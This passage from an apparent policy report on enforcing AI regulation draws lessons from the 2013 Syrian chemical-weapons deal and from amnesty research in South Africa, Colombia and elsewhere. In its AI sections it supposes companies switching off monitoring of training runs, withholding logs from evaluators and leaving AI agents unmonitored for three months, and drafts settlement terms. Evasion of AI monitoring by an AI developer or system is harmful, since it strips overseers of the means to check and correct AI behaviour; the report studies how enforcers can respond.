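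Each view therefore fits some violations. Chayes and Chayes's view fits better when a company files an incident report late because it doubted in good faith that the law's definition covered the event, or when a developer that has just crossed the revenue threshold lacks the staff to write its summaries. Suppose the chance of a repeat is 0.1 after help and 0.2 after a fine. With the other invented numbers unchanged and no onlookers, the expected loss is 2 if the enforcer settles and at least 4 if it punishes, even if the company never retaliates. The enforcer should therefore help the company and clarify the rule.

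Downs and colleagues are the better guide when a company switches off monitoring to speed up a training run or withholds logs from its evaluator, because the gain is clear, the act is easy to hide, and rivals face the same temptation. If a settlement leaves a 0.6 chance of a repeat, the expected harm from settling is 12, and punishing has a lower expected harm unless the chance of losing access is above two in three.

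Wunderlich and colleagues similarly distinguish a treaty's core undertakings, such as not acquiring a banned weapon, from routine duties such as periodic reports, which help a treaty function but are not essential to its survival. This distinction is harder to draw for AI because most of the American duties now in force are duties to report, and an enforcer who treated every poor report as routine would have little left to enforce. The Montreal Protocol's members took reporting seriously because the treaty could not work without accurate figures, and SB 53 depends on accurate reports in the same way.

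A late report and a concealed one can look identical from outside, but internal messages showing who knew what and when can usually distinguish them. An enforcer who cannot yet tell the two apart has a reason to get those messages, by agreement or court order, before choosing between help and a penalty.

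## Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 to 2026

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin landed in Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility and blamed the rebels, who replied that only Assad's forces had sarin. Foreign governments could punish Syria for the attack or use the threat of punishment to disarm it, and within a month they had chosen disarmament.

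### From the attack to the agreement

A United Nations team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström had arrived in Damascus three days before the rockets landed. It had come to investigate reports of smaller attacks, after months of negotiation with Syria. The team needed Syria's permission to make the short drive to Ghouta, and got it on 25 August. A sniper hit the team's lead car the next day, but the inspectors still collected soil, rocket fragments and blood samples. On 16 September the team reported clear and convincing evidence that the rockets had carried sarin.

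Sellström's mission is a good argument for getting inspectors into a country before they are urgently needed. A team that had to negotiate visas and sites from Europe would have reached Ghouta weeks later, if at all, and evidence of sarin fades. The mission also shows the drawback of a narrow mandate, because it could establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons but not who had. The team partly overcame this limit by publishing the compass bearings from which some of the rockets had come, which outside analysts used to trace the rockets to government-held ground.

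President Barack Obama had warned a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". On 31 August he announced that he had decided on a limited strike but would first ask Congress, whose approval looked doubtful. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by surrendering all his chemical weapons. Russia was Assad's most powerful ally, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, took up the idea the same day. On 14 September, Kerry and Lavrov announced a framework in Geneva that gave Syria a week to list its weapons and called for eliminating them by the middle of 2014.

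Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, on the day of the framework. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) attributes the decision to Russian and American pressure and to Syria's wish to avoid airstrikes. So the threat of a strike helped bring Syria into the treaty before any strike took place, even though Congress might have refused to approve one.

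### What Resolution 2118 provided

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the convention. On 27 September its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, approved a timetable for destroying Syria's arsenal. The UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the timetable the same day in Resolution 2118, which also ordered Syria to give inspectors immediate and unfettered access to sites and people.

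The Security Council expressed its "strong conviction" that people who had used chemical weapons in Syria should answer for it, but it named no suspects and no court. It also gave nobody immunity, so prosecutors who took up the case years later did not have to break a promise to do so.

The clause on consequences was weaker than it looks. The Council decided that if Syria broke the terms, or anyone in Syria used chemical weapons, it would "impose measures under Chapter VII", the part of the UN Charter that covers sanctions and military force. The clause did not specify any measures or say who would decide that a breach had occurred. Settling either question required a new resolution, which takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members vetoes it. Russia, one of the five, had refused to accept a text that would authorise punishment in advance. Unlike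 a country accused under the old GATT rules, Syria could not block a penalty itself, but its ally Russia could.

### What left the country

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Most of them were ingredients for nerve agents, which Syrian troops mixed shortly before use. Inspectors arrived at the start of October 2013 and put the declared production equipment out of action within a month. No country volunteered to destroy the whole stockpile on its own soil, so Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals from the port of Latakia. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States destroyed most of the rest.

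| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disable equipment for making and filling weapons | 1 November 2013 | Met, with a day to spare |
| Remove the most dangerous chemicals | 31 December 2013 | Missed; the first shipment left on 7 January 2014 |
| Remove nearly all other chemicals | 5 February 2014 | Missed; the last shipment left on 23 June 2014 |
| Destroy the production facilities | 15 March 2014 | Missed; the work ended in 2018 |
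| Destroy all the chemicals | 30 June 2014 | Missed; the last declared chemicals were gone by January 2016 |

Four of the five deadlines in Syria were missed, but the United States was also late. It finished destroying its own chemical weapons in 2023, eleven years after its treaty deadline, though it had a far larger stockpile and no civil war. The work in Syria was also cheap. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that the trust fund for destruction received a little over €48 million in 2013 and 2014, not counting the ships and plants that governments supplied themselves. It also confirms that all the declared chemicals removed in 2014 have been destroyed, as have all 27 declared production facilities.

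The delays did help Assad in one way, because the governments that wanted the chemicals out needed his cooperation while any remained and had a reason not to confront him over anything else. Less than 5 percent of the chemicals had left by the end of January 2014, when the United States accused Syria of stalling and Syria cited the dangers of the road. The last 8 percent stayed near Damascus until June. In April 2014, before the final shipments had left, helicopters began dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns.

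### The attacks that followed

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of chlorine as a weapon, but countries need it to purify water and do not have to declare ordinary industrial supplies. Syria could therefore hand over every chemical it had declared and still have chlorine for barrel bombs.

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, set up a joint UN-OPCW investigation with the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks. During 2016 the investigators blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one with mustard gas. These attacks were the kind of breach described in Resolution 2118. In February 2017 the United States, Britain and France proposed sanctions in response, but Russia and China vetoed the draft resolution.

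Five weeks later, on 4 April, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The joint investigation held the Syrian government responsible and concluded that the sarin had probably been made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile. Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town. In October and November 2017 it vetoed three attempts to extend their mandate, the first of them two days before they reported, and the investigation closed.

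The consequences that followed came from outside the Council. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) notes that the United States launched airstrikes after Khan Shaykhun and again after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018. Britain and France joined the second round. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted to give the organisation its own team for identifying perpetrators. They could do this because no state has a veto in the OPCW's full conference. In its first report, in 2020, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine.

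The number of people killed by chemical weapons over the whole war is uncertain. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), published by Syria's state news agency, gives an estimate of 3,234 deaths and more than 14,000 injuries from Nidal Sheikhani, who directs a Syrian centre that documents the attacks. His totals cover attacks from October 2012 to 2019, including Ghouta. No later attack came close to the scale of Ghouta. Two likely reasons are that the government had lost most of its ingredients for sarin and that it feared a large American response, both of which resulted partly from the events of September 2013.

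### A declaration nobody could confirm

From 2014 a team of OPCW specialists compared Syria's declaration with samples, documents and interviews. It found traces of chemicals at sites where Syria had not declared them. Syria amended its account many times, often after the team confronted it with a discrepancy, and the new versions raised new questions.

In May 2026, the OPCW reported that it still could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete. It had raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved seven. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria did not declare or could not account for.

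The inspectors knew that the figures did not add up, and could say in some detail where, but they couldn't find what was missing. Access under the deal was very useful for the arsenal Syria had admitted to, since inspectors could count it and watch it leave, but it gave them little beyond a well-founded suspicion about the part Syria had hidden.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and all the chemical weapons it still held, and to settle the open issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the conference of member states voted by 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its vote and its eligibility for the Executive Council. The OPCW had never done this to a member.

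Syria then refused a visa to the lead expert of the team examining its declaration, and the team's full consultations in Damascus stopped for more than two years, although other inspectors still visited Syria's main military research sites. The timing looks like retaliation, but Syria had been obstructing the team for years and might well have found another pretext, so only part of the lost access should be attributed to the penalty.

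The suspension achieved little while Assad was in power. With Russian aircraft fighting on its side, his government cared little about the right to vote in The Hague, and certainly valued it less than a secret stock of weapons. An enforcer considering a similar penalty should ask what the violator would have to give up to escape it. To end the suspension, Assad's government would have had to admit that he had lied for seven years and gassed his own citizens.

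### After Assad

Rebels took Damascus in December 2024, and Assad fled to Russia. Israel immediately bombed what its foreign minister called Syria's "residual chemical weapons capabilities", to keep them out of the hands of radicals. In February 2025 Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, met Syria's new leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa, for talks described in al-bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks* (2025) as "long, productive and very open". Inspectors returned in March. According to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025), the new authorities gave them visas, security escorts and full access to sites and personnel.

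Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now had information that more than 100 others might have played a part in the programme. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and interviewed several of the programme's former experts. They concluded that at least four of the locations might need to be declared. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. OPCW (2026) reported in March that it had begun reassessing the whole programme, including a complete inventory of sites, equipment and munitions.

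The largest find came in May 2026, when inspectors discovered dozens of munitions, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at undeclared locations in the coastal north and the centre of the country. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council on 4 June that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (United Nations, *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*). Sampson (2026), in *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition*, writes that the bombs matched those dropped on Ltamenah.

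At the Council's next meeting on the subject, in September, the American representative described the munitions awaiting destruction as empty M4000 aerial bombs and Volcano rockets, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The find therefore proves that Assad kept undeclared munitions designed for chemical attacks, but not that he kept a large quantity of sarin to fill them. However, Syria's amended declaration of June 2026 does include a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, along with another production facility and two storage sites.

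Russia's representative told the Council in September that Russia had seen no clear, verifiable evidence tying the discoveries to Assad's government, and that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war. Islamic State did use mustard gas, but the M4000 is an aircraft bomb, and Syria's rebels had no aircraft. The material comes from a government with a strong motive to blame its predecessor, so it helps that OPCW inspectors took part in the search and checked the bombs against the new declaration themselves.

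Syria destroyed 42 aerial bombs within three months of the find. Inspectors verified the destruction in August, and the OPCW announced it on 2 September. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Sabrina Dallafior, who succeeded Arias, called it the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. In early November OPCW inspectors identified what they believe to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

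The OPCW also restored Syria's rights, by making an exception to its 2021 decision. Under that decision, Syria would regain them only once the OPCW's director-general had reported that it had carried out all three of the 2020 demands. In May 2026 the OPCW still recorded that Syria had completed none of them. But in November 2025 the member states had voted to let the Executive Council restore the rights in the light of "any progress made", and had declared that this set no precedent. The Executive Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, with the 19 issues still open.

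The exception was sensible, because the original condition would have kept a government that opened its archives under the same penalty as one that had refused a visa. The suspension may also have been more useful in 2026 than it had been under Assad, because the new government wanted its rights back. Turkey's representative had pressed for their return at the June meeting.

Even a willing government has trouble accounting for a secret programme it did not run. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders vanished from a site in the Aleppo area after Syria had reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army is investigating. The inspectors had to leave in March 2026, shortly after the war in Iran began, and returned only in May. Syria's ambassador to the UN has complained that Israeli attacks forced the cancellation of some visits. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told *Arms Control Today*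 that he doubts Syria will ever have a fully accurate declaration.

### The documents and the courts

The new government's most useful contribution to accountability may be its documents. It handed over 34 sealed boxes in January 2026 and three more in March. By June Syria put the total at more than 60,000 pages, and by October Sheikhani put it at about 100,000 documents. He said they cover how the programme made, stored and moved its chemicals, the roles of staff at research centres, and who gave the orders to use the weapons. Inspectors had no prospect of seeing such orders under Assad.

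French judges began investigating the 2013 Ghouta attack in 2021, after a French-Syrian woman and a Syrian human rights group filed a complaint. In November 2023 they issued warrants for Assad, his brother Maher and two generals. France's highest court threw out the warrant for Assad in July 2025. Lemos (2025), in *The French Court of Cassation Endorses Head of State Absolute Personal Immunity*, explains that the court held that a serving head of state has complete immunity from foreign courts, even for crimes against humanity, and Assad was still in office when the judges issued the warrant.

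The ruling did not end the case. The court's presiding judge said new warrants were possible now that Assad had lost power, according to *France's top court annuls arrest warrant against Syria's Assad*. That same summer, French judges issued a new warrant over the 2013 attacks. France has issued three warrants for Assad since 2023, according to L'Orient Today's *Lebanon receives French judicial request to detain high-ranking former Syrian regime officials*, but he remains in Russia, which is not expected to hand him over.

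His subordinates have been easier to arrest. Lebanon arrested Bassam al-Hassan, one of the two generals, in November 2026 and handed him over to France on 2 December (ABC News, *Former Assad aide held in France over chemical attack that killed hundreds*, 2026). Prosecutors opened a formal investigation of him the next day and kept him in custody. Syrian authorities have arrested other men over the Ghouta attack. CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reported in September that Syria was preparing its first court hearing for suspects linked to the programme.

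### What a strike or a prosecution could have done in 2013

The case against the 2013 deal depends on whether the alternatives were better. Obama had planned a short, limited strike on the units and equipment that delivered the weapons. Bombing the chemicals themselves risked spreading them over nearby towns. General Martin Dempsey, then the most senior American officer, told the Senate in July 2013 that seizing Syria's chemical weapons would take thousands of troops and could cost well over $1 billion a month. Even then, he thought, the United States would control only some of the weapons.

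The strikes of 2017 and 2018 give a rough idea of what a strike in 2013 might have achieved. In April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which it believed the Khan Shaykhun attack had come. Chlorine attacks continued, and the Douma attack followed a year later. A larger strike then hit research and storage sites, and afterwards reports of chemical attacks nearly stopped. But by then Assad had recaptured the rest of Ghouta and needed such weapons less, so it's hard to know how much the strike contributed to the decline.

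A strike in 2013 would probably have made Assad more careful for a time. But it would have left most of the 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons in Syria, with no inspectors to count them, and it might have removed the threat that made him hand them over. The best argument for a strike is that it would have shown other governments that they would be punished for gassing civilians, though nobody can measure how much that would have been worth.

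Prosecution was even less promising at the time. The International Criminal Court is not bound by head-of-state immunity (Euronews, 2025), but Syria never joined it, so the court could act only if the Security Council referred the case. France proposed a referral in May 2014, covering crimes by all sides, and Russia and China vetoed it. A French warrant for Assad in 2013 would have been void because he had immunity as a sitting head of state, as was the case with the warrant issued ten years later. Judges could have charged generals, but no police force able to reach them would have arrested them.

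Charges might also have made disarmament harder. Inspectors depended on the people who knew where the weapons were to give them access. Those people had helped to make or use the weapons, and an officer facing a warrant has good reason to obstruct inspectors. The Council avoided that problem by leaving prosecution for later without promising immunity. It gave up little by doing so, because evidence from the inspections survived. The OPCW still passes what it holds to a UN body that prepares cases on Syria for prosecutors.

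The missed alternative most worth regretting is a better deal. The Security Council could in theory have written penalties into Resolution 2118 that would take effect unless it voted to stop them. Russia would almost certainly have refused, and Assad probably wouldn't have signed anything without Russia. But the United States could have stated publicly that it would treat any later chemical attack, including one with chlorine, as a reason to strike. It didn't need a Security Council vote to say that, although Congress was reluctant to back a threat.

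### What the deal did and what Assad's fall did

Defenders of the deal can point out that it removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from Syria in the middle of a civil war. The last shipment sailed in June 2014, the month Islamic State declared its caliphate across parts of Syria and Iraq. The group later made and used its own mustard gas, and would presumably have used better materials if it could get them. The deal also kept inspectors working on Syria for more than a decade, and their work showed that Syria's declaration was false long before Assad fell.

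Critics answer that Assad came out of the crisis stronger. In August 2013 he faced the threat of American missile strikes, and by October the disarmament project could not proceed without him. The threat of force receded while his army went on killing civilians with conventional weapons. He also kept a reserve and used it, since the sarin that fell on Khan Shaykhun most likely came from the arsenal he had promised to give up. Britain's representative told the Security Council in June 2026 that the new finds were further proof of his effort to "actively deceive the international community".

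Both accounts are accurate, and they mostly concern different weapons. The deal worked well for the weapons Assad admitted to having, but it failed to stop him from using those he had kept. It was probably the best choice available in September 2013. The worse failure came after the Council agreed to investigate the chlorine attacks of 2014 and 2015. The investigators blamed the Syrian government, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions, and Assad learned that the consequences clause meant little.

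The discoveries of 2026 are poor evidence that patient inspection eventually uncovers everything. When Assad fell, inspectors had been asking about the gaps for ten years and had closed seven of 26 issues. They found the munitions about 14 months after returning to a country whose new rulers wanted them to succeed. The archives, the witnesses, the restored rights and al-Hassan's arrest all depended on the military victory over Assad, which had nothing to do with the OPCW or Resolution 2118.

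Al-Sharaa's government inherited a treaty obligation to declare and destroy whatever it found, which the OPCW considers binding regardless of any change of government. Inspectors arrived with a legal mandate, a list of 19 unanswered questions, and twelve years of samples and interview notes to check against the archives. Without the 2013 deal, the new government might have inherited something close to the original 1,300-tonne stockpile, less whatever Assad had used or other armed groups had carried off.

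## Deciding whether to offer amnesty, and on what terms

In 2013, the Security Council left open whether anyone would stand trial for the gas attacks in Syria. Negotiators often settle that question with an amnesty, a legal measure that removes criminal liability for a category of crimes. A blanket amnesty protects everyone in a group, whatever they did and whether or not they admit it. A conditional amnesty requires disclosure or other conduct, and people who break the conditions lose it. An attorney general who drops a fine against an AI company in return for its logs is making a similar conditional offer on a smaller scale. There are still too few AI settlements to compare, so the best evidence comes from civil wars and countries leaving dictatorship.

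### Bargains first or trials first

Snyder and Vinjamuri (2003), in *Trials and Errors*, dispute human rights groups' long-standing argument that trying the perpetrators of one atrocity helps to deter the next. They write that "Justice does not lead; it follows." On their account, laws restrain armed groups only after a political bargain has produced a government able to enforce them. Until then, people who still command soldiers may fight to avoid trial.

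Their advice depends on how strong the accused are. A government can put violators on trial if they are too weak to disrupt the new order, as Greece did after its junta fell in 1974. If the violators could start killing again, outsiders must either commit enough force to contain them or offer a deal that leaves them "weak but secure".

In 2001 Macedonia's government settled with ethnic Albanian guerrillas and gave them an amnesty that excluded crimes the international tribunal for Yugoslavia could prosecute. When the tribunal decided to investigate rebel atrocities, the guerrillas destroyed evidence of mass graves, which gave hard-line nationalists a pretext to renew the fighting. An AI company that settles with one enforcer and then learns that another is investigating has a similar reason to destroy its records.

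*Trials and Errors* offers limited evidence for its argument. Snyder and Vinjamuri reviewed 32 civil wars between 1989 and 2003 and looked for cases where abuses fell, peace held and democracy improved. Of the nine successes they list, five had a formal or tacit amnesty, three had trials and truth commissions but no amnesty, and one had only a truth commission. They acknowledge that this tally cannot show whether peace in the former Yugoslavia came because of the trials or in spite of them.

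Kathryn Sikkink, a political scientist at Harvard, is the best-known defender of prosecution as a deterrent. Kim and Sikkink (2010), in *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries*, compared 100 countries and found that prosecutions led to better protection of human rights and had some deterrent effect in other countries too. They attribute this both to the punishment itself and to a change in what officials regard as acceptable. Scheffer, reviewing Sikkink's book *The Justice Cascade*, reports her conclusion that prosecutions have not tended to make abuses worse, even during civil wars.

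Sikkink later worked with scholars who think trials and amnesties can complement each other to test the two positions. Their paper, *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi et al. 2019), found that new democracies that prosecuted went on to have less torture, unlawful killing, disappearance and political imprisonment. Those that granted amnesties saw gains in civil and political rights, such as free speech and fair elections. The two policies seem to help with different things, so a general verdict for either side is hard to defend.

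### What followed the amnesties

Geoff Dancy, that study's lead author, had earlier tested whether amnesties help to end wars. *Deals with the Devil?* (Dancy 2018) used data on all amnesties enacted during or after internal wars since 1946. *The Impact of Amnesties on Violence and Peace*, his plain summary of the results, counts 297 amnesty laws aimed at ending civil war. Governments passed 60 percent of them during the fighting.

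Of the 297 amnesties, only 77 protected people responsible for serious human rights violations. Nicaragua's 1990 law, which pardoned all crimes since July 1979, is a clear example. Nepal's 2006 peace accord is a less clear one, because it promised to act against abuses but also to withdraw ongoing cases. Guatemala's 1996 law does not count because it excluded genocide, torture and forced disappearance.

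Amnesties passed during the fighting did not make wars more likely to end, and wars with such amnesties lasted longer. In the simplest version of the model, the odds that a war ended in a given year were about two-thirds lower where the government had offered an amnesty. Dancy attributes this to rebels taking such an offer as a trick or as a sign that the government is weakening.

Amnesties passed after fighting had stopped reduced the chance of a return to war, and they worked better when they were part of a peace agreement. Former enemies often go back to war because neither trusts the other to keep the deal, and a promise not to prosecute ordinary fighters removes one reason for distrust.

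Dancy found no such benefit from amnesties that forgave atrocities. The proposed reason is that they teach future rebels that extreme violence goes unpunished. This result is weaker than the other two. When the analysis doesn't first match similar conflicts, the rate of renewed fighting is about 53 percent lower with amnesties that excluded atrocities and about 47 percent lower with those that covered them. The second estimate rests on fewer cases and could more easily be due to chance. The data suggest that forgiving atrocities gains little beyond what a narrower amnesty achieves, but they don't prove that it undermines peace.

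*How and When Amnesty during Conflict Affects Conflict Termination* (Daniels 2020) is more favourable to amnesties granted in wartime. Daniels recorded 269 of them between 1975 and 2011 and distinguished between ways a war can end, such as a negotiated settlement or a government victory. Amnesty worked more as reassurance that the government would keep its word than as a reward for ending the fighting. It could lead to a negotiated settlement, but it could also give the government a military advantage.

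An enforcer can use an amnesty offer to separate people who want to cooperate from those who don't, as happened in Algeria's civil war. A 1999 law drew in about 1,500 fighters, mostly from the more moderate of two rebel armies. When it expired, the president issued a decree covering even the worst crimes, and between 2,000 and 4,000 more fighters came in. The army slowly overwhelmed those who remained, and by 2002 the harder-line group had effectively disappeared.

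Ansorg and Kurtenbach (2023), in *Promoting Peace and Impunity?*, also report that Daniels found only formal amnesties promoted negotiated settlements, whether or not they covered atrocities. Their own study follows the effects for longer. Across 40 post-war countries from 1990 to 2016, those with amnesty laws had more impunity, meaning that some citizens, police or soldiers could break the law without consequences. A peace agreement, or democracy at the end of the war, reduced the risk of impunity.

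El Salvador, which Snyder and Vinjamuri count as a success, looks worse by this measure. One law let the guerrillas become a political party. A second, passed by a parliament that the economic and military elites controlled, protected those responsible for gross abuses on both sides. The war never resumed, but for the next quarter century the country had between 40 and more than 100 murders per 100,000 people each year. The rate has fallen steeply since then. Poverty and gangs also contributed to the killings, so nobody can say exactly what share of them the second law caused.

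International courts have not ended amnesties for atrocities, and they may have made some rebels more eager to get them. In 1998, states agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator. In data on conflicts from 1946 to 2014, the estimated chance that a rebel group with bases abroad received an amnesty for atrocities rose from about 9 percent in conflicts that ended before 1998 to about 28 percent in later ones. For groups without foreign bases, it fell from 18 to 6 percent.

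A likely explanation is that rebel leaders can no longer live safely in exile. Mahamat Nouri, a Chadian rebel leader, lived in France until the French authorities arrested him in 2019. He then sought guarantees from Chad's government and returned home under a 2022 agreement that included an amnesty. For rebels with foreign bases, amnesties at home were also more common when the International Criminal Court was more active in the host country. If this explanation is right, pressure from one enforcer can make a settlement with another more attractive, which is the opposite of what happened in Macedonia. The difference may be that Nouri's deal let him move out of the French authorities' reach.

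### How selection distorts the record

Governments use amnesties more in intense wars and in countries that have tried them before, and less where judges are independent. Intense wars are also less likely to end in any given year, with or without an amnesty. A simple comparison of wars with and without amnesties would therefore make amnesties look harmful even if they had no effect.

To account for differences between conflicts, Dancy compared ones that were alike in intensity, judicial independence, whether the rebels wanted territory, whether the country was becoming a democracy, and how many amnesties had come before. Matching can only account for measured factors, and no dataset will record that a government offered amnesty because its spies reported that the rebels were close to giving up.

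Studies of prosecution have the same difficulty, and the bias can run in either direction. Countries with strong courts and active human rights groups hold more trials but might have improved even without trials, which would make trials look more effective than they are. But demand for trials is also greatest where abuses were worst, which would hide their benefit.

AI regulators will produce a misleading record in the same way. They will tend to settle when an evaluator's access is most at risk, so the record may show that companies that settled later restricted access more often than companies that paid fines. An enforcer can make the record more useful by writing down, before choosing a response, how likely it thinks each one is to end access.

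### South Africa's exchange of amnesty for disclosure

Few amnesties require people to tell the truth about what they did. PeaceRep's *Amnesties* (2026), a research consortium's summary of 318 conflict-related amnesties in 94 countries from 1990 to 2023, reports that just over half had no conditions. About 45 percent required steps towards ending the war, such as surrendering or disarming, and 13 percent required people to contribute to truth, justice or reparations for victims. Forty-one percent extended to international crimes or serious human rights violations.

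*Amnesties and Inclusive Political Settlements* (Mallinder, 2018) put that last share at 22 percent, using an earlier version of the same database that held 289 amnesties. The 29 added since are too few to account for the difference, so the researchers must have reclassified many of the older ones. Shares like these depend heavily on how researchers interpret vague legal texts. Mallinder also suggests why amnesties so rarely require people to tell the truth. Disclosure damages the reputations of those who must agree to it, so they resist it, and their success depends on their bargaining power.

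South Africa granted amnesty only to applicants who disclosed all the relevant facts and showed that they had acted with a political objective between 1960 and 1994. They did not have to apologise. The settlement that ended apartheid in the early 1990s had promised amnesty in principle, and a 1995 law set these terms. A committee led by judges decided each application separately, and held public hearings for killings, torture and other gross abuses. Amnesty ended applicants' criminal liability and prevented victims from suing them.

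The committee received about 7,100 applications. By the most widely quoted count, it granted 849 and refused 5,392, though later tallies of grants are higher. Many of the applicants it refused were prisoners whose crimes had no political purpose.

Whether people applied for amnesty in South Africa depended heavily on whether they expected prosecutors to convict them. Eugene de Kock, who had commanded a police death squad, went on trial in 1995 and received two life sentences the next year, and many security policemen applied. In October 1996 a court acquitted Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, of involvement in a massacre. Few senior army officers applied afterwards.

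People whom the committee turned down or who never applied were supposed to face trial. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which housed the committee, passed about 300 cases to prosecutors, who brought only a handful to court over the next two decades. The committee refused amnesty to policemen involved in the death of the activist Steve Biko, and in 2003 the authorities announced that they would not prosecute them. Vusi Pikoli, a former head of the prosecuting authority, later alleged in court papers that members of the government had interfered. In 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up a commission of inquiry into the claim.

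In South Africa, the people who confessed in public bore the shame, while most of those who lied or stayed silent faced no consequences. The amnesty offer brought out facts that trials would probably never have established, because many of the crimes had left no witnesses other than the perpetrators. But it worked only as long as people believed the threat of prosecution, and South Africa could not credibly make the same offer again.

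The choice facing an applicant comes down to one comparison. Disclosure is worthwhile if

p × S > R + D

where p is the chance of conviction for someone who stays silent, S is the sentence, R is the reduced penalty for those who disclose, and D is the cost of the disclosure itself, such as disgrace or lost work. South Africa set R at zero, the most generous offer possible. After Malan's acquittal p was close to zero for a general, and even a free pardon was not worth a humiliating public hearing.

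### Colombia's shorter sentences for truth

Colombia's 2016 peace agreement with the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army, kept R above zero for the worst crimes. Ordinary members received amnesty for rebellion and related offences. The amnesty excluded war crimes and crimes against humanity, and the agreement sent those most responsible for them to a new tribunal, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, which also tries soldiers.

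| What the accused does | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Tells the full truth and accepts responsibility at the start | 5 to 8 years of restricted liberty outside prison, doing work that benefits victims |
| Admits responsibility only during the trial | 5 to 8 years in prison |
| Denies it and is convicted | 15 to 20 years in prison |

The scale gives people a reason to confess early. Suppose someone expects 17.5 years in prison if convicted at a contested trial, and the full eight years of restricted liberty after a prompt confession. If a year of restricted liberty were as bad as a year in prison, confessing would be the better choice once the chance of conviction passed 46 percent. If it is only half as bad, the threshold is 23 percent. The offer can work even if the tribunal can't convict everyone, but people must believe it can convict some.

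The tribunal has also revoked benefits. Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's negotiators, announced in 2019 that he was taking up arms again, and the tribunal expelled him, which returned him to the ordinary courts. Most of the roughly 13,000 people who had joined the process stayed in it.

The main drawback was delay. The tribunal opened in 2018 and passed its first sentences in September 2025, giving seven former FARC leaders eight years of restricted liberty for a policy of kidnapping. Two days later it sentenced twelve former soldiers for murdering civilians and presenting them as guerrillas killed in combat. Many Colombians thought the terms were too soft. Voters narrowly rejected the first version of the agreement in 2016, and Congress then approved a revised one.

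Colombia did better than South Africa on the most important point, because people who refused to cooperate still faced a working court. It is too early to say whether the sentences will deter anyone.

### How companies differ from rebels

The strongest argument for offering amnesty to rebels is that a commander who rejects a deal can restart a war, and amnesty may prevent deaths on the scale of Algeria's civil war, which killed between 44,000 and 150,000 people. An AI company that rejects a deal can withhold information, move some of its operations or fight in court. These are serious obstacles to oversight, but they justify much less forgiveness than the risk of another war does.

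Relocation is the weakest threat, because EU rules would still apply to any model sold there, and moving researchers and computing capacity abroad is slow and expensive. Litigation is more of a problem, since it can take years and the company's lawyers will probably tell staff to stop talking freely to outside evaluators. Withholding matters most, because a company can do it quietly in a few days.

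Snyder and Vinjamuri's test therefore favours penalties in most AI cases, because American and European courts work and no developer can overthrow them. But if an enforcer depends on access that a company can withdraw, the company has something like the strength of an undefeated army. The enforcer then has a reason to bargain over that access, but little reason to forgive anything the law already lets it investigate. A government that broke an AI agreement would be closer to the rebels, or to Assad, because it could expel inspectors and no court could stop it.

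Dancy's point about future rebels probably applies more strongly to companies. There are only a few frontier developers, their lawyers read each other's settlements, and any of them could be next. Daniels's finding about reassurance applies too. Just as rebels who disarm cannot easily defend themselves if the government breaks its word, a company cannot take back internal messages it has handed over. It will want a formal, binding promise first, rather than an informal assurance from an official who may leave office next year.

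The percentages from civil wars don't transfer at all. They describe armed groups, and the outcome they measure is renewed fighting.

### Terms for an AI settlement

An offer of leniency makes sense when the company or its staff know something important that the enforcer could not find out soon by other means. The violation should already have stopped, because a company that receives an offer while still breaking the rules may conclude that holding out will bring better terms. The enforcer must also be ready to go to court if the company refuses. South Africa's generals, for example, had no reason to accept even a free pardon once the threat of prosecution had gone.

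The terms below are a draft for the company whose evaluator found a group of AI agents that nobody had monitored for three months.

| Question | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Which acts? | The failure to monitor the agents on an attached list, between two stated dates |
| Who is protected? | The company, from this attorney general's fine; individual employees only if each gives a full account |
| What must it disclose? | Within 30 days, a list of every agent it ran in that period, the surviving logs, all internal messages about the lapse, and any similar lapse it knows of |
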